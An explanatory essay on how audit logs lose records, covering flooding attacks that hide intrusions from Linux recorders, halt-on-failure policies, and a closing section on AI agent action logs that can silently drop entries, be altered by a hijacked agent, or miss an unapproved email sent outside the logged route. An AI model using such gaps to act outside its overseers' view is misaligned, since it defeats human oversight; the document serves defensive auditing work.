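Suppose each record has an independent 10% chance of being lost, and an intruder's visit produces three records: a login, the copying of a file and a logoff. All three would be lost in only 1 in 1,000 visits (0.1³). About 27% of visits would be missing at least one record, but an investigator would nearly always have something to follow up.

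Now suppose the system loses every record for six minutes of each hour and none in the other 54. The average loss is still 10%, but a visit of a few seconds almost always falls entirely inside or entirely outside those six minutes. The system therefore loses all three records for nearly one visit in 10, about a hundred times as often as if it lost each record independently.

Real overloads fall between these two cases, because a full queue still accepts some records as others leave. If a system is overloaded for a ninth of the time and loses 90% of its records while overloaded, the average chance of losing any one of the intruder's records is again 10%. The chance of losing all three is about 8%, but it rises to 73% if the intruder knows when the system is overloaded and acts then.

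Bansal and colleagues' measurements suggest that losses on Linux come in bursts. They checked the kernel's queue every two seconds and found that the backlog grew while kauditd was waiting to run, then fell sharply once it ran. The kernel drops records for lack of space only when the queue is full, so those losses cluster around these waits.

### Losses without an attacker

Those measurements used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, running a drone's autopilot. The autopilot's main control loop ran 100,000 times, at speeds from 100 to 400 times a second. Linux Audit, the combination of the kernel's audit code and auditd, lost records at every speed above 100 times a second. The queue had room for 50,000 records, and any larger size made the machine panic or hang. Slowing the loop might have saved the records, but the loop keeps the drone stable.

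Ellipsis, a system by Bansal and colleagues that merges repeated records, lost nothing in the same test and needed a queue of only 2,500. They accept that it cannot guarantee zero loss during an attack, because a malicious program can produce an unlimited number of new events. A video program on the same kind of machine made at most 48 recorded calls a second, and Linux Audit lost none of its records.

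More powerful computers also lose records when they are busy. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that record system activity so that investigators can trace which program affected which file. Each test produced a known number of events, such as 50,000 program launches, and compared it with the number recorded. Four tools that arrange their records into a graph lost 90% to 100% of events in most tests. One of them, SPADE, gets its records from auditd and lost 91% to 99%. Most machines don't launch 50,000 programs in a row in ordinary use, so these figures describe busy periods, not a typical day. An administrator can use the same method to measure losses on a particular machine.

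Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, confirmed that records are lost mainly because events arrive too fast. When they ran a single copy of a program that imitates a mail server, two research tools lost much of its activity: CamFlow missed about 66% of events and ProvBPF about 98%. The losses gradually fell when they added pauses to the program. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, captured everything only when the test programs ran about three times slower.

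Auditd lost no records in these tests, but it slowed one test program to about a fifth of its normal speed and the mail program to about an eighth. It seems to have avoided losing records by making the programs wait until it caught up.

### Flooding a system that drops records

An attacker can create a busy period deliberately. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies "super producers", programs that produce a very large number of events in a short time. A super producer doesn't need administrator's rights. An attacker may not even need to run a program on the machine, because enough requests to a complicated website can turn its software into a super producer.

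Jiang and colleagues ran one flooding process on each processor core for 30 seconds, on virtual and physical machines. They compared their own system, NoDrop, with Sysdig, Linux Audit and LTTng, another tool for tracing what a Linux system does. In a separate test, they tried to hide an intrusion.

| Recorder | Lost on 1 core | Lost on 32 cores | Lost on 32 cores with the largest usable buffer | Intrusions that left no record |
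|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% to 33% | 98.5% to 98.9% | 86% to 88% | 115 to 120 of 120 |
| LTTng | None | About 60% to 72% | 50% to 52% | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | Over 99% | 120 of 120 |
| NoDrop | None | None | Not applicable | 0 of 120 |

Sysdig loses a larger share of events on machines with more cores because every core can produce events but only one thread collects them. On one core, it kept about 69% of the events. If 32 cores produced 32 times as many and the collector handled no more than before, Sysdig would keep about 2%, which is close to the measured result. A faster server with more cores can therefore make the audit trail less complete.

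When Jiang and colleagues ran a flood on every core, Linux Audit lost nearly everything once the flood reached 1% of its full speed. Sekar and colleagues found that auditd lost nothing, but they ran one program at a time. The two teams may also have used different settings, such as how long programs wait when the queue is full. Neither result shows how auditd behaves on every machine.

For the intrusion test, Jiang and colleagues put two websites on a 16-core server. Twenty simulated visitors kept the first website busy enough to overload the recorder. The researchers then broke into the second, and counted an attempt as successful if the recorder kept no trace of the intruder's connection. At least 107 of 120 attempts succeeded against each of the three existing tools.

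The test was favourable to the attacker, who knew which tool was running and how to break in. But the flood could come from a different website than the one under attack. In half the tests, the researchers used a Linux feature called control groups (cgroups) to give each website its own limit on processor time. This barely helped. Both websites' events still went to the same collector, so the busy website crowded out the other's records while staying within its limit.

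Larger buffers did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave Sysdig and LTTng 768 megabytes per core and Linux Audit room for 77,000 messages, and found that anything larger crashed the system. Sysdig's losses on 32 cores fell by only about 11 to 12 percentage points, and part of that gain probably came from the test being short, since a larger buffer only delays losses. The documentation for *go-audit*, another program that collects Linux audit records, also says that a larger buffer may help but that giving the program less data is best.

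A flood can also help an intruder who has already taken over the machine and can easily destroy records still in memory. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, existing tools held tens to hundreds of thousands of records in memory, up to about a second's worth. An automated attack could erase the record of the break-in before it reached the disk.

### Flooding a system that keeps every record

If a system refuses to lose records, an attacker can exploit that to attack the machine's availability. The US guide of 1987 pointed out this danger for systems that halt. Jiang and colleagues found that it can also happen without a halt, because a collector that tries to keep up takes processor time from everything else.

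They tested this with two modified versions of Sysdig. One ran a collector thread on every core, as CamFlow does. The other blocked a program when its buffer was full, until the collector had emptied the buffer. The flooded website could use up to 80% of the processor time and a second website up to 20%.

With no collector running, the limits kept the flood from affecting the second website. That website lost up to 40.1% of its performance with ordinary Sysdig, up to 55.6% with a collector on every core, and up to 83.7% with the blocking version. The limits failed because Linux did not count the collector's work toward the flooded website's share. An administrator could limit the collector too, but it would then fall behind, and the system would have to drop records or make programs wait longer.

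Without limits on either website, the second one began to slow down when the flood reached about 34,000 packets a second. With either modified version of Sysdig, it began to slow down at about 15,000, so the attacker needed less than half as much traffic.

An attacker can therefore use the same flood to hide an intrusion if the system drops records, or to slow down other people's programs if it keeps them. Ordinary Sysdig had both problems, since it dropped most events on large machines and still slowed the second website considerably.

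Jiang and colleagues argue against limiting how many events each process may produce, because normal activity varies too much to choose a good limit and an attacker could spread the flood over many processes. They also tried merging related events inside the kernel before recording them. This removed more than 70% of the events but could process only 2,000 a second on each core, while the flood easily produced 100,000. Programs spent so long waiting for events to be merged that they almost stopped.

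### NoDrop: each thread records its own events

NoDrop makes each thread use its own processor time to record what it does. It handles a system call in these steps:

1. The kernel carries out the call.
2. NoDrop puts a record of it in a buffer that belongs only to that thread.
3. If the buffer still has room, the thread continues.
4. If the buffer is full or the thread is ending, NoDrop pauses the thread and runs a small piece of recording code in its place.
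5. When this code has emptied the buffer, the thread carries on.

This is a form of blocking, but each thread waits only for its own records. A program that floods the system spends more time recording, so it has less time to produce new events. It cannot push out other programs' records, because they are in different buffers. Limits on processor time also work again, because Linux counts the recording toward the program's own use.

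NoDrop lost no events on any of the eight machine configurations, and none of the attempts to hide an intrusion succeeded. In a test, a flood from another program slowed the Nginx web server by at most 5.1% on a single-core virtual machine and 0.5% on a 32-core one.

Across the test applications, NoDrop added an average of 6.58% to the running time compared with Linux without auditing. This was 6.30% less than with Sysdig. The slowdown varied widely between programs. The mail-server program, which works with many small files, took about 19% to 31% longer with NoDrop when there was no flood. On 32 cores, Sysdig slowed that program less than NoDrop because Sysdig's collector could run on a spare core. But Sysdig can lose records, so part of its advantage may come from doing less work.

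NoDrop's design creates a new risk because its recording code runs inside the memory of the monitored program, and that program may be malicious. NoDrop protects the code by placing it at a random address and giving it its own working memory. A processor feature called memory protection keys keeps the rest of the program out of that working memory. Many recent processors have such a feature, but older ones may not. The code also runs with more privileges than the program, so NoDrop delays any signals to the program until the code has finished.

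An attacker can still slow down a program by making it produce the flood itself. On a website with many customers, one customer's requests could therefore slow it down for the others. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the kernel part of NoDrop is secure and that storage is reliable, so "zero loss" does not cover a full disk. A crash could also destroy records, because a thread's latest records exist only in memory until its buffer fills, which may take a long time if the thread does little.

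### Faster recorders

Sekar and colleagues instead made the recorder faster than the programs it monitors. Their system, eAudit, runs small programs inside the kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature that checks such programs for safety before loading them. Its records average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd. It collects up to 100 records on each core before moving them to a shared buffer, and it wakes the program that writes them to disk only once every eight batches.

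Batching matters because eAudit spends most of its time using the shared buffer and waking the other program. On a 12-core machine, these two steps take about 3.7 microseconds (0.8 + 2.9), so doing both for every call would limit eAudit to a few hundred thousand calls a second. Batching cuts the time per call to about 0.01 microseconds (0.8 / 100 + 2.9 / 800), which would allow tens of millions. In the most intense test, programs made about 17 million calls a second and eAudit recorded them all. Without batching, it lost up to 60% of events in some tests.

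It loses few records, but it made the test programs take about 18% longer on average, or 5.8% longer excluding the three designed to make as many calls as possible.

Houssel and colleagues also found that eAudit lost no records, which is valuable evidence because they did not help build it. They point out that it saves work by writing a plain stream of events, which leaves the graph to be built later. Unlike NoDrop, eAudit does not make a fast program wait, so it avoids losing records only if the recorder keeps up. A machine with many more cores might need larger batches, and more records would then be in memory if it crashed.

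Protecting records against tampering can increase losses, because computing a tag for each record takes time. Zhao and colleagues report that other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their records under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. When they added their signing method to eAudit, it ran slowly and lost a significant number of records. Nitro avoids this by signing on each core separately and controlling how quickly records move between its buffers. These figures come from Nitro's own designers, just as eAudit's and NoDrop's come from theirs.

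A recorder that keeps up with a flood also fills the disk sooner. Sekar and colleagues' test recorded far more kinds of call than most administrators would choose, and auditd wrote 26 gigabytes during a three-minute run of the mail-server program. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte disk would fill in less than 12 minutes. Smaller records such as eAudit's would delay this, but an attacker who can keep the flood going can still trigger whatever response the administrator chose for a full disk.

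## Why operators usually chose to keep running

Windows, Linux, SQL Server and Solaris 11 all keep running by default when they lose audit records, so an administrator who wants the system to halt has to configure it that way. The argument for halting is a serious one, and the US defence department still tells administrators of some products to turn it on.

### The argument for halting

The argument has three premises:

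1. An unrecorded action is worse than no action.
2. Stopping the machine prevents unrecorded actions.
3. Audit failures are rare enough, or suspicious enough, to justify the cost of stopping.

The claim that it is better to prevent an action than to leave it unrecorded is usually false for any single action. If a hospital's computer cannot log that a nurse opened a patient's chart, the patient is still better off if the nurse reads it. A defender of halting can reply that nobody knows in advance which actions will go unrecorded. They may include a thousand charts opened for good reasons and one copied for sale, and the harm from the one may exceed the benefit from the thousand. This is a fair reply, but it bases the case for halting on an estimate of how likely the bad action is and how much harm it does, rather than on a principle.

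Stopping the machine prevents further actions on it, but not the action whose record failed. An abrupt stop can also destroy other records still in memory. Staff still have work to do, and if they cannot reach a server, they may send files through personal email, where their employer has no audit trail. Defenders of halting can answer that one missing record is better than thousands, and that an employer can forbid the workarounds.

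A harder objection to answer is that refusing only the actions that need a record would prevent the same actions with less disruption. Many systems don't offer this option, however. Windows, for example, can only halt or carry on. Halting may also work better against an intruder who has deliberately broken the recorder, because it cuts the intruder off, whereas refusal relies on software the intruder may control. But an intruder with that much control could also turn off the halt before touching the recorder.

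The claim that audit failures are rare or suspicious is the easiest to dispute. Disks fill up because nobody archived the old logs, and recorders crash because of bugs. An attacker can also cause a failure by flooding the machine, so a failure is some evidence of an attack, but only weak evidence if the disk has been filling for months. The best defense of the claim is that administrators can make ordinary failures rare with a large disk and regular archiving, which makes the remaining failures more suspicious.

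### When stopping pays

Whether to stop the machine depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the gap in the trail hides misuse;
- *L*, the extra loss from having no record of that misuse;
- *C*, the cost of the outage.

Stopping pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even chance is *C* / *L*.

The extra loss is only the damage that a record would have prevented. With a record, investigators might find a thief sooner, or warn 200 customers instead of 200,000. The rule leaves out the rest on the assumption that an intruder who finds the machine stopped will come back when it is running. If a halt would make the intruder give up, *L* should include all the damage.

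Suppose that an outage costs $50,000 and that having no record of misuse would cost an extra $2 million. The break-even chance is then 50,000 / 2,000,000, or 2.5%. If one gap in 100 hides misuse, carrying on costs $20,000 on average and the machine should keep running. If one in 20 does, carrying on costs $100,000 on average and the machine should stop. These figures are invented, and so are the changes to them in this table:

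| Change to the example | Outage cost | Extra loss that halting avoids | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $2 million | 2.5% |
| A busy server that costs ten times as much to stop | $500,000 | $2 million | 25% |
| An archive that few people use | $2,000 | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Another machine has copies of most records | $50,000 | $200,000 | 25% |
| Halting comes too late to prevent half the extra loss | $50,000 | $1 million | 5% |
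| A 1% chance that the sudden stop ruins data worth $1 million | $60,000 | $2 million | 3% |

The chance of misuse is the hardest number to estimate. An organisation can't rely on counting past cases, because misuse that left no record may never come to light. The chance also depends on how often harmless failures occur. If a machine has ten ordinary audit failures a year and an attacker causes one every four years, about 2.4% of its failures are malicious (0.25 / 10.25), which is just below the break-even point in the first row. If better maintenance cuts the ordinary failures to two a year, the share rises to 11% (0.25 / 2.25), and halting becomes the better choice. The rule therefore favours halting on well-maintained machines. A neglected machine with the same setting would stop far more often, mostly because of harmless failures.

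Different failures also call for different responses. An administrator might put the chance of misuse at 0.1% when a disk has filled slowly, and at 20% when the recorder fails suddenly on a disk with plenty of room. If misuse would cause an extra loss of $2 million, carrying on costs an average of $2,000 in the first case and $400,000 in the second. CrashOnAuditFail can't distinguish between these cases because it has one value for every kind of failure. Linux has separate settings for a full disk, a disk error and a lost record in the kernel, but an attacker who knows that a full disk won't stop the machine can fill the disk.

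Attackers can also exploit either policy by flooding the audit log, to hide a theft if the machine drops records or to cause an outage if it halts. An administrator should therefore estimate the chance of misuse if the machine keeps running, and include outages that attackers might cause when estimating the harm from halting.

### What the configuration guides recommend

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many machines halt on an audit failure, so the evidence that operators usually kept their systems running is indirect. It consists of vendors' defaults, which many administrators never change, and the guides that tell administrators which defaults to change.

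The US defence department's guides are called Security Technical Implementation Guides, or STIGs. Each one is a long list of settings for one product, with a check an inspector can run for each. A failed check is called a finding.

The STIG for Windows 2003 domain controllers treated the halt as a fallback, mainly to alert sites that had no better way to notice a logging failure. According to STIG Viewer (2015), a site did not need CrashOnAuditFail if it had a documented policy, and procedures it could prove it followed, for promptly noticing when a machine stopped writing to its logs. The policy also had to cover protecting and archiving the logs. A site without such a policy had to turn on the halt for all its servers and any other machine it considered critical. The STIG gave the rule its lowest severity and noted that regular archiving would prevent the stoppage.

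The STIG for Windows Server 2012 was stricter. STIG Viewer's *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* (2015) required the halt "unless availability is an overriding concern" and rated the rule medium. It is dated less than two weeks after the Windows 2003 guide, so both approaches were in force at once. The check repeated the exception but did not explain how a site could show that it applied, and its registry test counted any value other than 1 as a finding. An inspector who relied on the registry test alone would have failed a server even if the site had a good reason to keep it running.

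The exception comes from a general requirement for operating systems, also called *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure*. It approves two alternatives when availability matters more. If storage has run out, the system must keep producing records and overwrite the oldest. If the system loses contact with the central server that receives its records, it must queue them locally until the connection returns or someone collects them by hand. The requirement does not list dropping new records as an acceptable choice.

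The halt later disappeared from the Windows guides. The *Microsoft Windows Server 2012/2012 R2 Member Server Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2020), on cyber.trackr.live, no longer includes it among the audit options. Networked machines must instead copy their records elsewhere in real time, and stand-alone machines must do so weekly. The guide for Windows Server 2025 has the same copying rule and also omits the halt.

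The Red Hat guides kept the halt requirement. For Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10, STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must take appropriate action when a critical audit processing failure* (2026) requires the kernel's panic mode unless the site has documented that availability is an overriding concern. The halt again serves as an alarm, because the stated reason for it is that staff might otherwise not know that auditing was failing.

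auditd has its own rules. For disk errors on RHEL 8, STIG Viewer's *The RHEL 8 System must take appropriate action* (2026) sets auditd to halt the machine. If the site decides that availability is more important and documents this with its security officer, it may choose syslog, which only sends a warning. Yet the check accepts syslog without asking to see the document. It even accepts other settings if the administrator can show that the system responds appropriately in some other way. The rule for a closely related system, *AlmaLinux OS 9 audit system must take appropriate action*, has the same default and the same exception for availability, but treats any setting other than syslog, single or halt as a finding.

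According to STIG Viewer (2024), the RHEL 9 check for a full disk passes the settings syslog, single and halt, and an administrator who has chosen anything else must explain it. An administrator who chooses rotate therefore has to justify it to the inspector, even though rotate loses only old records, which is close to the overwriting that the general requirement approves. No justification is needed for syslog, which loses new records.

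Outside defence, many organisations use benchmarks from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS). Tenable, which sells security scanners, turns these into automatic checks. For Windows, Tenable's *Ensure 'Audit: Shut down system immediately ...' is set to 'Disabled'* recommends disabling the halt, which is also Microsoft's default. Tenable's *1.2.10 Audit*, a check for Windows Server 2008, recommends the same even for CIS's high-security profile, which accepts reduced functionality for stricter settings.

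CIS gives the opposite advice for Linux. Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* belongs to Level 2, the stricter, optional part of the benchmark. It argues that in "high security contexts" the need to detect intruders and prove who did what outweighs availability. The advice may differ because auditd can shut Linux down in an orderly way while the disk still has some room, whereas Windows crashes. Tenable's check for Windows Server 2003 advises leaving the halt off because of the abrupt shutdown, the administrative burden and the risk that someone will flood the log to stop the server.

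| Guide | Advice on audit failure | How a site can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| STIG, Windows 2003 domain controllers | Halt | Have a policy for noticing that logging has stopped |
| STIG, Windows Server 2012, in 2015 | Halt | Decide that availability is an overriding concern |
| STIG, Windows Server 2012, in 2020 | No halt among the audit options; copy records elsewhere | No exception needed |
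| STIG, RHEL 10, kernel | Panic | Document that availability is an overriding concern |
| STIG, RHEL 8, disk error | Halt | Document the decision and choose syslog |
| CIS, Windows | Do not halt | Follow the benchmark |
| CIS, Linux | Halt before the disk is full | Leave out Level 2 |

Most of these guides either advise against halting or let the site opt out. But a guide shows only what an organisation recommends, and a site may opt out without good reason or ignore the guide.

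### Explaining the choice

Many audit failures are ordinary faults, and operators who have seen a few will be reluctant to stop a machine for the next one. Red Hat's *Why the system shutdowns abruptly with security audit error?* describes servers that auditd halted because disk space was low. The servers shut down again during startup, presumably because the disk was still nearly full. Someone repairing such a server cannot simply log in and delete old files, so a small fault leads to a long outage. Red Hat lists versions 6 to 10 as affected. On Windows, bugs made some machines crash during a normal shutdown.

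Support articles cannot show what share of audit failures are harmless, because an administrator with a full disk asks the vendor for help, while one who finds an intruder probably calls an investigator. Still, intruders probably cause only a small minority of failures, since disks fill up on every kind of machine and most machines have no intruder at any given time.

Operators are also more likely to notice an outage than a gap in the audit trail. Users complain within minutes when a mail server stops, but nothing visible happens when a server stops recording, and the administrator may find out a day later, as Bigonville did on Linux, or never. An operator who remembers three outages and has never discovered a harmful gap will conclude that halting does more harm than good. That may be correct, but the operator's experience is poor evidence for it, because a gap that hid a theft would have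 looked the same as one that hid nothing.

Fear of blame may also lead administrators to keep machines running. If a server halts on a Monday morning, everyone can see that the administrator's setting stopped it, but someone who discovers a missing record a year later may blame the intruder, the vendor's default or nobody. The administrator therefore bears a larger share of the outage's cost than of the loss from a missing record. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the administrator bears half of the outage's cost but only a tenth of the extra loss. The administrator's break-even chance is then $25,000 / $200,000, or 12.5%, while the organisation's is 2.5%. For any chance between the two, the administrator would keep the machine running against the organisation's interest.

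This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking administrators. If it is right, the defence guides offer a remedy by taking the decision away from the administrator. On RHEL 8, the site has to document its choice with a security officer. For SQL Server, STIG Viewer's *SQL Server must by default shut down upon audit failure* (2025) leaves the decision to the application's owner, provided the official who authorises the system to operate agrees. Whoever chooses is then more likely to answer for both kinds of loss.

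Copying records to another machine may have made the halt seem unnecessary. The later Windows guides fit this explanation, since they require copying but no longer require a halt, though they give no reason for the change. OpenDev's role for securing OpenStack servers also relies on a remote log server, but only to send the warning that the disk is full.

Copying records to a central server protects against only some failures. If the local disk fills up but the machine still sends each new record to the server, the trail is complete there. A copy also survives if an intruder deletes the original. But if the kernel drops a record because its queue is full, the record reaches neither the local log nor the server. Administrators who relied on copying instead of halting could therefore still lose records when a flood of events filled the queue or the recorder stopped working.

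Copying records elsewhere can't explain the whole pattern either, because the Red Hat guides kept the halt even though Linux machines can also do this. The best-supported explanation is that a halt is expensive and can be triggered by ordinary faults or by attackers. Microsoft and CIS both warn about the cost and the attackers. Gaps in the audit trail were also invisible and blame was uneven, which probably made the decision easier and may have led some operators to keep running when a halt would have been better for the organisation.

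### Where halting survived

The SQL Server guide, dated December 2025, still requires a shutdown on audit failure, including when space for records runs out. The rule does not apply if the system's documentation gives availability priority over a complete audit trail. The guide requires the database to undo all unfinished transactions as it stops, so a shutdown need not leave changes half made. The operating system and any other programs on the machine can also keep running. For both reasons, the outage does less harm than a crash of the whole machine, which lowers the break-even chance.

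The same guide expects systems that need a complete trail to rank mostly below MAC I, the mission assurance category for the systems that military operations depend on most. Under the rule, the choice depends on both the loss from a missing record and the harm from stopping, and on a MAC I system both may be very great. Halting makes most sense where a missing record would be serious and people can wait for the machine, as with a database of personnel investigations that staff consult during office hours. A pump controller is the opposite case, which is why IEC 62443 protects its essential functions.

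A milder form of halting also survived, in which the system acts before any record is lost. *RHEL 10 must take action when allocated audit record storage volume reaches 95 percent* has auditd switch the machine to single-user mode at that point. If the audit store is 100 gigabytes, 5 gigabytes are still free, enough for about 5 million one-kilobyte records. An administrator at the console can then archive the old logs and still leave a record of doing so. But users lose access to the machine while its audit trail is still complete, so on a busy server someone has to respond to the earlier warnings.

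The SQL Server guide requires enough resources for auditing to avoid a shutdown "in all but the most extreme situations". A site that does this has few ordinary audit failures, so it has few needless outages and more reason to suspect misuse when the database does stop.

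## Where AI agent logs lose records, and what the rules say about it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, such as programs that send email, edit files or run commands. Its action log records its tool calls and anything else it does that has outside effects. Developers can build this log from debugging software, which by default drops records when it cannot keep up. The rules for such logs, most of them still drafts, deal mainly with what a record contains and how to protect it. They give little guidance on what an agent should do when a record cannot be stored.

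### Who writes the action log

The model cannot send an email or open a file by itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program called the agent runtime does this for it. The runtime sends the model a list of messages, makes any tool call it finds in the reply and adds the result to the list, repeating these steps until the model finishes the task. The list then usually contains every tool call and its result, which makes it an obvious source for an action log, but the runtime keeps it to help the model choose its next step, not to protect evidence.

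Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to a kernel, the tools to system calls and the model to an untrusted user. On Linux, an ordinary program cannot alter the kernel code that records its actions, but agents often lack that separation. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, and in all of them the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes over such an agent through a malicious message might therefore be able to change a log file on the same machine. Some agents of this type can also rewrite their own code, which could include the code that writes the log.

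### Telemetry built for debugging

Telemetry is data that a program sends out so that developers can monitor and debug it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard with software for many programming languages, collects telemetry in units called spans. A span describes one operation, such as a tool call, with its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for this software, describes a "batching processor" that works as follows by default:

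1. When an operation is over, the program ends its span and the processor puts the span in a queue in memory.
2. The processor sends a batch as soon as the queue holds 512 spans, or after about five seconds if it holds fewer.
3. If the queue already holds 2,048 spans, the processor drops new ones.

Under the specification, code that receives a finished span should not block the program or raise an error. The tool call is already over by then, so it would be too late to refuse it anyway.

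A single agent is unlikely to fill the queue. At one tool call a second, filling it would take 34 minutes even if no spans left. A server that runs many agents can fill it much sooner. Suppose the server produces 200 spans a second and the machine that receives them stops responding. The processor waits up to 30 seconds before it cancels an attempt to send a batch, and it cannot start another in the meantime. The queue fills in about 10 seconds, and the server loses nearly 4,000 spans in the remaining 20.

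The processor also handles only finished operations. If the program crashes 20 minutes into a database update, that update leaves no span. OpenTelemetry lets developers run their own code when a span starts, which could write an intent record, but the standard processors do not do this.

Some settings discard records even when nothing is wrong. Many developers keep only a sample of their spans to save space. One example in the specification keeps every span from a shop's checkout but only 10% of most other operations, and whatever follows from an operation is kept or dropped with it. If a developer sampled an agent's runs at 10%, nine runs in ten would leave no spans. That sample is enough to measure how fast a program runs, but it would usually lack the record of who emailed a document.

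Long runs can also lose records if a developer logs the whole run as one span and each tool call as an "event" inside it. By default, a span can hold 128 events, and the software may discard the rest. A run with 200 tool calls would then lose the records of 72, and the program's own log should contain a single message about the loss.

OpenTelemetry handles a full queue differently depending on the programming language. The Go version, according to *batch_span_processor.go*, has a BlockOnQueueFull option for developers who do not want it to drop spans. The Rust version, in *span processor with async runtime.rs*, counts dropped spans, much like the lost counter on Linux.

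These losses can be hard to diagnose. In *Grafana UI truncates trace rendering at 2560 spans*, a user could see only 2,560 spans in Grafana, a program that displays telemetry, no matter how many the test script produced. The user spent days looking for the fault in Grafana and the storage behind it, then concluded that OpenTelemetry's Python software was silently dropping the rest. The 2,560 figure supports this explanation because it equals one full queue plus one batch (2,048 + 512).

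OpenTelemetry bases its defaults on the assumption that users would rather lose telemetry than have the software significantly change how their program behaves. The software may stop a program at start-up, for example because of a bad setting, but must not make it fail later. This is sensible for debugging, since a shop should not stop selling because its monitoring server is down. But the assumption depends on telemetry being inessential to what the program does, whereas an audit trail is part of the trusted computing base. A developer who uses telemetry as an audit trail has therefore accepted a fail-open rule that OpenTelemetry chose for a different purpose.

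### An agent framework with its own audit log

Agent logs designed for auditing can have the same weakness. *audit.rs*, a source file in the open-source agent framework Zeph (Andrei G, 2026), writes an entry for each tool call with the time, tool, command, result and duration. Requests to other machines get an additional record with the same identifier as the tool call's entry.

If the program cannot write an entry, it puts a message in a separate error log and carries on. According to a comment in the code, it does this "so that audit failures never interrupt tool execution". The function that writes the entry returns nothing, so the code that calls it cannot tell whether the write worked. A developer who wanted to stop the agent after a failed write would have to change the function first. If the write failed because the disk was full and the error log is on the same disk, the error message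 may be lost too.

As with OpenTelemetry, the rule is stricter at start-up. If the program cannot open the log file, it returns an error, which the developer can use to stop the agent from starting. But if the disk fills up after the agent has started, the agent keeps working without an audit log. An administrator who tests the system by giving it a bad file path may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent cannot run without one.

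An investigator would have trouble detecting the missing entries. Log entries have no serial numbers, so a lost one leaves no gap in a sequence. A logged request to another machine could reveal that a tool call's entry was lost, if the request's identifier matches no logged tool call. But both kinds of record go to the same file, so a full disk would usually stop both.

Andrei G's code reflects one developer's choice, and other frameworks may be stricter. But it shows that a log can have "audit" in its name and still give the agent no way to detect a lost record.

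### Why a signed log can be incomplete

Developers can protect an action log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Operators can also sign the entries to show who wrote them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make. Zhao argues that signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete. They protect existing entries but cannot reveal one that was never written.

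Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must approve the recipient and the attachment. An authorisation server records these approvals. All external email passes through a mail gateway, which keeps its own log. In one part of the example, the agent's log lists three emails with attachments and the gateway's log lists four, even though the agent's log is signed and chained and passes every check.

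Without the gateway's log, nobody would have known about the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that its own log did not cover, that log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

Zhao also proves that the agent's log could not have settled the matter alone. Applied to this example, the proof compares two possible histories:

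| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | Three, all approved | The same three, and a fourth that nobody approved |
| Entries in the agent's log | Three | The same three |
| Entries in the gateway's log | Three | Four |
| Did a person approve every email? | Yes | No |

An auditor who has only the agent's log can't tell whether a person approved every email. The log is identical in the first history, where a person approved them all, and in the second, where at least one was not approved, so any method of judging from the log gives the same result in both. Either "yes" or "no" would be wrong in one of the histories, so a method that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

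Signing the log does not help, because the signatures cover the same three entries in both histories. If the firm regularly gave an outside party the chain's latest fingerprint, that would expose only changes to entries already in the chain. Serial numbers do not help either if the agent never assigns one to the missing email. According to Zhao, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 deliberately introduced omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

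The gateway's log lets the auditor tell the two histories apart, but it shows only that someone sent the fourth email. To establish that nobody approved it, the auditor also needs a complete log from the authorisation server.

### What a missing record proves

The firm claims that a person approved every email in March. An auditor needs much less evidence to disprove this claim than to support it. In another part of the example, the agent emails an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat window records that a user confirmed the email, but the authorisation server's log has no approval for it. If that log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim, even if other records are missing.

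The verdict changes if the server's log is missing records. For a different email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the firm lost the server's records for that hour while moving them to new storage. Either nobody approved the email or the record of the approval was lost. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor should call the case undecidable, name the missing record and report the loss as a separate failing.

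This treats the firm fairly if the loss was an accident, but it could reward carelessness, because a firm that loses its approval records can leave unresolved a violation that would otherwise have been proven. Reporting the loss separately removes that advantage only if the loss itself has consequences for the firm. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing.

The proof also sets a very high standard, because it covers only methods that are never wrong. Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and materiality, which professional auditors use to decide how much checking is enough and which errors matter. Suppose a firm has tested its recorder under heavy load and found that it loses one record in a million. An auditor could reasonably believe that its log of 2,000 emails is complete, although this would not be proof. The auditor would also have to trust the firm,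 because the tests can't show whether someone deliberately kept an email out of the log.

Zhao's proof assumes that the gateway accurately records everything that passes through it, but a real gateway can also run out of disk space or drop records from a full queue. Suppose the agent's log misses 5% of 2,000 emails, the gateway's log misses 2%, and the losses are unrelated. The agent's log then lacks 100 emails and the gateway's lacks 40, but only about 2 are missing from both (5% × 2% × 2,000), so comparing the logs would reveal nearly all the losses. But if a single network fault stopped both recorders, the same emails could be missing from both logs, and the comparison would not reveal the loss.

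Even a perfect gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. An agent that can run commands might upload a document to a website instead of emailing it. A mail gateway would have no record of that, so the firm would need to record web traffic as well. Zhao accepts that logs cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded route.

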